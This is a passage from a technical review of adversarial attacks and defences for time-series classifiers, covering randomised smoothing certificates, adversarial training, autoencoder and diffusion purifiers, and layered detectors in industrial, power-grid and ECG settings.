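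Choosing a defence's settings on the test data makes it look better than it is. Suppose ten versions of a defence all have a true robust accuracy of 50%. On 28 test series, the best of the ten will score about 64% on average if their errors are independent. Detection thresholds, training budgets and stopping points should therefore be chosen on separate validation data. Choosing the most damaging attack for each test series is fair, however, because a real attacker could also try several.

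### What a certified guarantee adds

Attacks can only put an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate proves that no change within a stated distance can alter the predicted label, which gives a lower limit. If 60% of test series have correct, certified labels at some distance and 75% are still classified correctly under every attack tried at that distance, the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%.

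Proving that a neural network has no adversarial examples is an NP-complete problem, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, so the time needed may grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Normalising each window also adds operations that verification tools can't handle without special approximations. The CERN team therefore relied on attacks instead of proofs.

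Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a series, classifies each copy and takes a vote. A small change to the original series can shift the vote only slightly, so a clear majority guarantees the label up to some distance. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a winning class that has a probability of at least $p_A > 0.5$, the $L_2$ radius is

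$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.4$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.93. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) stresses that the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, because $p_A$ is an estimate from a limited number of copies. The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not the original network, and only to the series tested.

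*Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* tested smoothing on six UCR datasets with 1,000 noisy copies per series. The table shows results for a single InceptionTime network on three of those datasets. The last column divides the average radius by the square root of the series length, which gives the largest $L_\infty$ budget that fits within that radius.

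| Dataset | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy | Average $L_2$ radius | $L_\infty$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0.4 | 100% | 0.979 | 0.087 |
| CBF | 1.6 | 93.1% | 2.051 | 0.181 |
| CricketX | 0.4 | 83.1% | 0.814 | 0.047 |
| CricketX | 1.6 | 78.5% | 2.078 | 0.120 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.243 | 0.019 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 1.6 | 54.8% | 3.228 | 0.251 |

On CBF, smoothing gives a useful guarantee and reduces accuracy only slightly. On ChlorineConcentration, accuracy was 82.1% with noise of 0.1, and the average radius becomes large only after much of that accuracy is lost. A radius means little without the accuracy, because a classifier that gave every series the same label would have an unlimited radius.

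An $L_2$ certificate gives little protection against small shifts in time. In May 2026, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, published what they describe as the first certificate for DTW distance. It applies to anomaly detection, where a model gives each window of data a score and raises an alarm above a threshold. Their method takes the median score of 1,000 noisy copies, calculates an $L_2$ radius $r$ within which the decision can't change, and converts it to a DTW radius:

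$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M \quad \text{if } r > R, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

$R$ measures how much the series varies within four steps of each measurement, and $M$ is the largest contribution to $R$ from a single time step. With $r = 1$, $R = 0.6$ and $M = 0.2$, the DTW radius is 0.62. If $R$ is 1 or more, there is no guarantee, so the certificate is more useful for smooth series. It also covers only alignments that match measurements at most four steps apart.

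In the main experiments, the share of windows with a radius above zero ranged from 10.56% to 99.86%, depending on the dataset and model. The model with 99.86% was practically useless, with an F1 score of 0.003. The certified F1 score, which assumes the worst possible attack within a given distance, is more informative. On satellite data, one model had a certified F1 score of about 0.5 against attacks within a DTW distance of 0.2 that were meant to hide anomalies.

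Liu and colleagues also ran a DTW-based attack on four datasets. On one, UCR-1, the F1 score under attack was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with an $L_p$ certificate and 0.948 with the DTW certificate. The attack's budget of 1.0 was larger than the average certified radius, so these scores are mostly experimental results, not guarantees. They are also "point-adjusted", which means a detector gets credit for a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any point in it. Liu and colleagues leave classification to future work.

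## Comparing and combining the two defences

A defender can use adversarial training, an autoencoder or both, but few studies test both defences on the same time series task. The most direct comparison is *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024), which attacks and defends classifiers that diagnose faults in a simulated chemical plant.

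### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

The Tennessee Eastman Process is a simulated production line that drifts from normal operation into one of 28 faults. The version used here has 100 runs of each fault, and each run records 52 sensor values at 2,000 time steps. A classifier receives a window of 32 steps and labels it as normal or as a particular fault. The data have a standard deviation of 1.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained three networks. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats the window as one list of 1,664 numbers. The GRU is recurrent, and the temporal convolutional network (TCN) uses filters that cover only the current and earlier steps. They used six attacks with budgets from 0.015 to 0.30:

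- random noise, which moves every value up or down by $\epsilon$
- FGSM
- PGD
- DeepFool
- C&W
- a transfer attack, which runs FGSM on a surrogate MLP trained on the target's inputs and outputs

The five defences were adversarial training, an autoencoder, quantisation (rounding the data to a fixed set of levels), a penalty on the classifier's sensitivity to small changes, and defensive distillation. Adversarial training used equal amounts of clean and PGD-attacked data, with perturbation budgets drawn at random up to 0.3.

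The autoencoder was only a reformer. Its simple linear layers learned to remove added noise, and the classifier then trained on its output. It never flagged or rejected a window, so the study gives no detection rates.

| Network and defence | Clean | FGSM, 0.09 | PGD, 0.09 | FGSM, 0.30 | PGD, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, none | 89% | 49% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| MLP, adversarial training | not given | 77% | 77% | 74% | 74% |
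| MLP, autoencoder | not given | 73% | 73% | 53% | 56% |
| GRU, none | 91% | 43% | 36% | 30% | 14% |
| GRU, adversarial training | not given | 75% | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| GRU, autoencoder | not given | 75% | 75% | 59% | 74% |
| TCN, none | 90% | 41% | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| TCN, adversarial training | 77% | 76% | 76% | 74% | 73% |
| TCN, autoencoder | 77% | 74% | 74% | 60% | 66% |

Each defence lowered the TCN's clean accuracy by 13 points. The drop was probably similar for the other two networks, which scored 76% or 77% with either defence under the weakest random noise.

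The two defences are almost equal at a budget of 0.09. At 0.30, the adversarially trained networks kept 71% or 72% accuracy under the most damaging of the six attacks, about 20 percentage points more than the networks with the autoencoder. The transfer attack cut the accuracy of the networks with the autoencoder to between 51% and 53%. Both the transfer attack and FGSM did more damage than PGD to all three of these networks, so PGD probably wasn't working properly. Pozdnyakov and colleagues don't say whether their gradients passed through the autoencoder. If the gradients didn't, an attack that accounts for the autoencoder could do even more damage.

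The random-noise results suggest that the undefended classifiers were fragile even without an attack. At a budget of 0.09, random noise lowered the TCN's accuracy from 90% to 51%, and FGSM lowered it only ten points further. Much of the defences' benefit therefore came from making the classifiers tolerate any disturbance of that size. The sensitivity penalty did little against FGSM at this budget but kept accuracy at 79% under the noise.

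### Quantisation and the combined defence

Rounding generally doesn't reduce the average change an attack makes. If the levels are 0.25 apart and FGSM raises a value by 0.05, the rounded value usually stays the same, but about one time in five it jumps by 0.25. Averaged over many values, the change is still 0.05. Quantisation may help mainly because the classifier retrains on coarse data and learns to tolerate small errors. With 32 levels, the TCN's accuracy was 82% on clean data and 77% under FGSM at a budget of 0.03, but only 49% at 0.09.

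Pozdnyakov and colleagues propose combining quantisation with adversarial training. Their preferred version uses 256 levels and FGSM examples with a budget of 0.1. It kept the TCN's clean accuracy at 89%, and accuracy under FGSM was at least 75% at every attack budget. But PGD cut accuracy to 58% at a budget of 0.09 and 42% at 0.30.

This looks like the usual failure of training against a single-step attack. The MLP's accuracy under FGSM rose slightly as the budget grew, from 82% at 0.03 to 84% at 0.30, while PGD cut it to 54% at a budget of only 0.06. Quantisation probably added little, because 256 levels are so fine that rounding alone left the TCN's clean accuracy at 90%.

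Defensive distillation gave even higher accuracy under gradient attacks, mostly because it hid the gradients. The distilled MLP kept 88% accuracy under both FGSM and PGD at 0.09, but only 44% under the transfer attack.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues conclude that only PGD training and the autoencoder worked against all the attacks, and that both reduced accuracy on normal data too much. They consider autoencoders promising but want further research on better architectures and on attacks against the autoencoder itself. Their autoencoder was very simple, so there is room for improvement. One obvious change is to train it to preserve the classifier's output, which worked much better on photographs than training for ordinary reconstruction.

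### Using a robust model only after an alarm

A loss of 13 points on clean data is hard to justify if attacks are rare. At a budget of 0.09, the most damaging attack left the undefended TCN with 39% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 76%. If a share $q$ of windows is attacked, adversarial training raises overall accuracy only when

$$37q > 13(1-q),$$

which means that more than 26% of windows must be attacked. The threshold falls to about 0.35% if an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one.

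A layered system can reduce this loss of clean accuracy by using the robust network only for suspicious windows. Suppose a detector passes 95% of clean windows and catches 80% of attacked ones, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. Clean accuracy is then $0.95 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 77 = 89.4\%$, and accuracy under attack is $0.8 \times 76 + 0.2 \times 39 = 68.6\%$. The system is more accurate overall than the undefended network once more than about 2% of windows are attacked. A false alarm also does less harm in this system, because the window still gets a label.

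An attack that evades the detector reaches the undefended network. If every attack does so, accuracy falls to 39%, whereas an adversarially trained network used on every window would keep it at 76%.

*DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) describes a layered system of this kind for regression rather than classification. It predicts how long an aircraft engine will run before it fails, using simulated sensor data from NASA. The detector computes 37 features for each window. Eight are simple statistics such as the mean and range, four measure irregularity (including sample entropy and detrended fluctuation), and 25 come from the hidden layer of a denoising autoencoder. An outlier model trained on clean data then flags windows with unusual features. Flagged windows go to an adversarially retrained network, and the rest go to the ordinary one.

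The better of two outlier models had an average $F_2$ score of 89%. Unlike F1, this score gives recall $R$ more weight than precision $P$:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}.$$

On one dataset, the score was 78% when 1% of windows were attacked and 98% when 20% were. Gungor and colleagues conclude that rare attacks are harder to recognise, but false alarms could also explain the difference. A detector that caught every attack and flagged 1.4% of clean windows would score 78% in the first case and 99% in the second. They also report the best score among several detector settings, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

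DODEM had a lower prediction error than either network alone when 1% to 20% of the windows were attacked at a budget of 0.1. Depending on the dataset and attack, its error was on average 21% to 49% lower than the ordinary network's and 15% to 37% lower than the retrained network's. These attacks targeted the prediction networks and not the detector, so the tests don't cover the weakness described above.

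### ROLDEF: detecting and cleaning network traffic

Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, in *ROLDEF*, use denoising autoencoders both to detect attacks and to repair the data. Their task is classification, but the data describe network traffic in an industrial system, and the classifier looks for 18 kinds of intrusion. An adversarial attack here disguises the traffic from the classifier. The system works as follows:

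1. Train four autoencoders to rebuild clean data, each on an equal mix of clean samples and samples from one attack (FGSM, a randomised FGSM, PGD or MIM).
2. Collect incoming samples into a window and pass them through one autoencoder.
3. Treat the whole window as attacked if the average absolute difference between input and output exceeds 0.01.
4. Clean an attacked window with whichever autoencoder gives the best classification results, and send the output to the classifier. Clean windows go straight to the classifier.

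Choosing the best autoencoder in step 4 appears to require the true labels, because the selection uses measures such as accuracy and F1. A deployed intrusion detector doesn't have those labels, so its results could be worse.

The table compares ROLDEF with adversarial training when the classifier is a neural network. All the attacks were transfer attacks computed on a surrogate.

| Windows attacked | Adversarial training: accuracy / F1 | ROLDEF: accuracy / F1 |
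|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% / 15.8% | 97.2% / 85.6% |
| 25% | 68.7% / 17.9% | 91.2% / 73.2% |
| 50% | 66.6% / 18.5% | 81.6% / 58.9% |
| All | 73.3% / 30.1% | 65.1% / 30.7% |

Adversarial training was 8 points more accurate than ROLDEF when all the windows were attacked, although Gungor and colleagues describe ROLDEF as best at every attack rate. The adversarially trained network did worse on clean data than on attacked data, which suggests that the retraining was unbalanced and the baseline was weak.

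That baseline strongly affects the main result, an average F1 improvement of 50.1% over adversarial training across six types of classifier. The improvement was 242.9% for the neural network but averaged only 11.6% for the other five. ROLDEF adds little running time, about 0.09 milliseconds per sample compared with adversarial training.

### Removing perturbations with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data. When used as a reformer, it adds noise to an input to mask the perturbation, then removes both.

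Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models*, applied this to measurements from the western US power grid. Their classifier labels 12-second windows from 41 sensors as normal, a voltage event, a frequency event or an oscillation. The purifier first computes

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}}\;n,$$

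where $n$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A network then estimates the noise and removes it in three steps. If the noise schedule rises evenly over its full range, their settings give $\bar{\alpha} \approx 0.993$, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The attacks had a budget of 0.05.

| F1 score | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.7% | 51.3% | 38.1% | 42.2% | 8.5% |
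| Low-pass filter | 96.4% | 64.9% | 60.4% | 92.7% | 42.4% |
| Diffusion | 96.1% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 94.9% | 91.4% |

The clean F1 score fell by only 0.6 points. Purification could be too slow for larger grids. It took 18 milliseconds per measurement with 40 sensors and 34 with 160, which is longer than the 33 milliseconds between measurements.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that the distance between the clean and attacked data shrinks during purification. Adding noise contributes little, shrinking the perturbation by only about 0.3% at these settings. The proof for the noise-removal steps assumes that the network responds to the perturbation almost as it would to random noise. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for perturbations that break this assumption. Cheng and colleagues report no such attack and don't compare their method with adversarial training.

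Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, did make that comparison, on radio signals with 24 types of modulation. Their denoiser was trained on mixtures of clean signals and noise. In use, it adds no noise but treats the incoming signal as already slightly noisy and rebuilds it in one pass. A setting between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (clean) specifies how clean the signal is assumed to be. A lower setting removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. Accuracy on clean signals was 80.4% at 0.90, 70.0% at 0.85 and 43.6% at 0.75.

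The table uses the 0.85 setting. Some figures for adversarial training follow from the relative improvements in the paper.

| | Adversarial training | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 63.5% | 70.0% |
| PGD at 0.10 | at most 35.1% | 42.3% |
| PGD at 0.20 | at most 30.8% | 37.1% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 30.2% | 60.1% |
| C&W, 9 iterations | 32.1% | 61.3% |
| Training time in GPU-hours | 14.68 | 1.21 |

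The saving in training time is convincing, but the robustness figures are less so. Liu and colleagues do not describe any attack through the denoiser. At a budget of 0.10, AutoAttack left 46.7% accuracy, doing less damage than PGD even though it includes an improved form of PGD. This suggests that the perturbations were too closely fitted to the original classifier to work well on the defended system. Liu and colleagues also considered accuracy under the test attacks when choosing the value of 0.85.

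Image researchers have tested diffusion more thoroughly. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) computed gradients through the whole purifier and still reported better results than adversarial training, but found the method too slow for real-time use. *NADD* (2026) describes the risk that purification can move an input into a different class. With an ECG, purification could erase the irregularity that the classifier should detect.

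### Choosing a defence

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) note in *INTARG* that defences often involve a trade-off between robustness, accuracy and computation. Answering five questions narrows the choice of defence.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the defender retrain the classifier? | Consider adversarial training | Put a detector or reformer in front of it |
| Can someone review rejected inputs? | A detector can raise alarms | Every input needs a label, so use adversarial training or a reformer |
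| Is computing power scarce in use? | Adversarial training adds no work after training | An autoencoder or diffusion model is possible |
| Are large perturbations plausible? | Detection is easier, but robust training costs more clean accuracy | Train with a small budget, and expect a detector to miss many attacks |
| Are false alarms expensive? | Set a very high clean pass rate, or relabel flagged inputs instead of rejecting them | A stricter detector is affordable |

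A wearable heart monitor that classifies 30-second ECG windows around the clock, for example, processes 2,880 windows a day. A detector with a 95% clean pass rate would raise 144 false alarms per user per day, and no clinician is available to review them. The battery also limits computation. The manufacturer can retrain the classifier on its own machines, so adversarial training with a small perturbation budget is the better starting point. In Ma and Liang's tests on 12-lead ECGs, a training budget of 0.01 gave substantial protection without lowering clean accuracy. The training should include smooth perturbations as well as PGD.

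A small budget may be realistic for this device. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) reports that a single perturbation limited to about 10 microvolts doesn't work well across patients, because their heartbeats differ too much. An attacker with that limit would probably need to compute a perturbation for each patient. The manufacturer might still add an autoencoder to clean up ordinary noise. *Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques* (2026) found that an autoencoder made noisy ECGs easier to analyse and kept clean ones usable, but it was tested on synthetic noise, not attacks.

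A plant fault classifier is different because engineers are on duty and can check an alarm against other instruments. If the classifier makes one decision a minute, a 99.9% clean pass rate means about 1.4 false alarms a day, which is manageable. Losing 13 points of accuracy on normal data could do more harm than a rare attack. The plant should therefore keep its ordinary classifier and put a detector in front of it, especially if a supplier controls the model and the plant can't retrain it.

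If retraining is possible, the engineers can use an adversarially trained network as a second check after an alarm. Its disagreement with the ordinary classifier shouldn't trigger alarms, because with clean accuracies of 90% and 77%, the two would disagree on at least 13% of clean windows, or 187 times a day. Before adopting any of these defences, the operator should test how much accuracy the classifier loses under random noise, since noise alone caused much of the loss on the Tennessee Eastman data.
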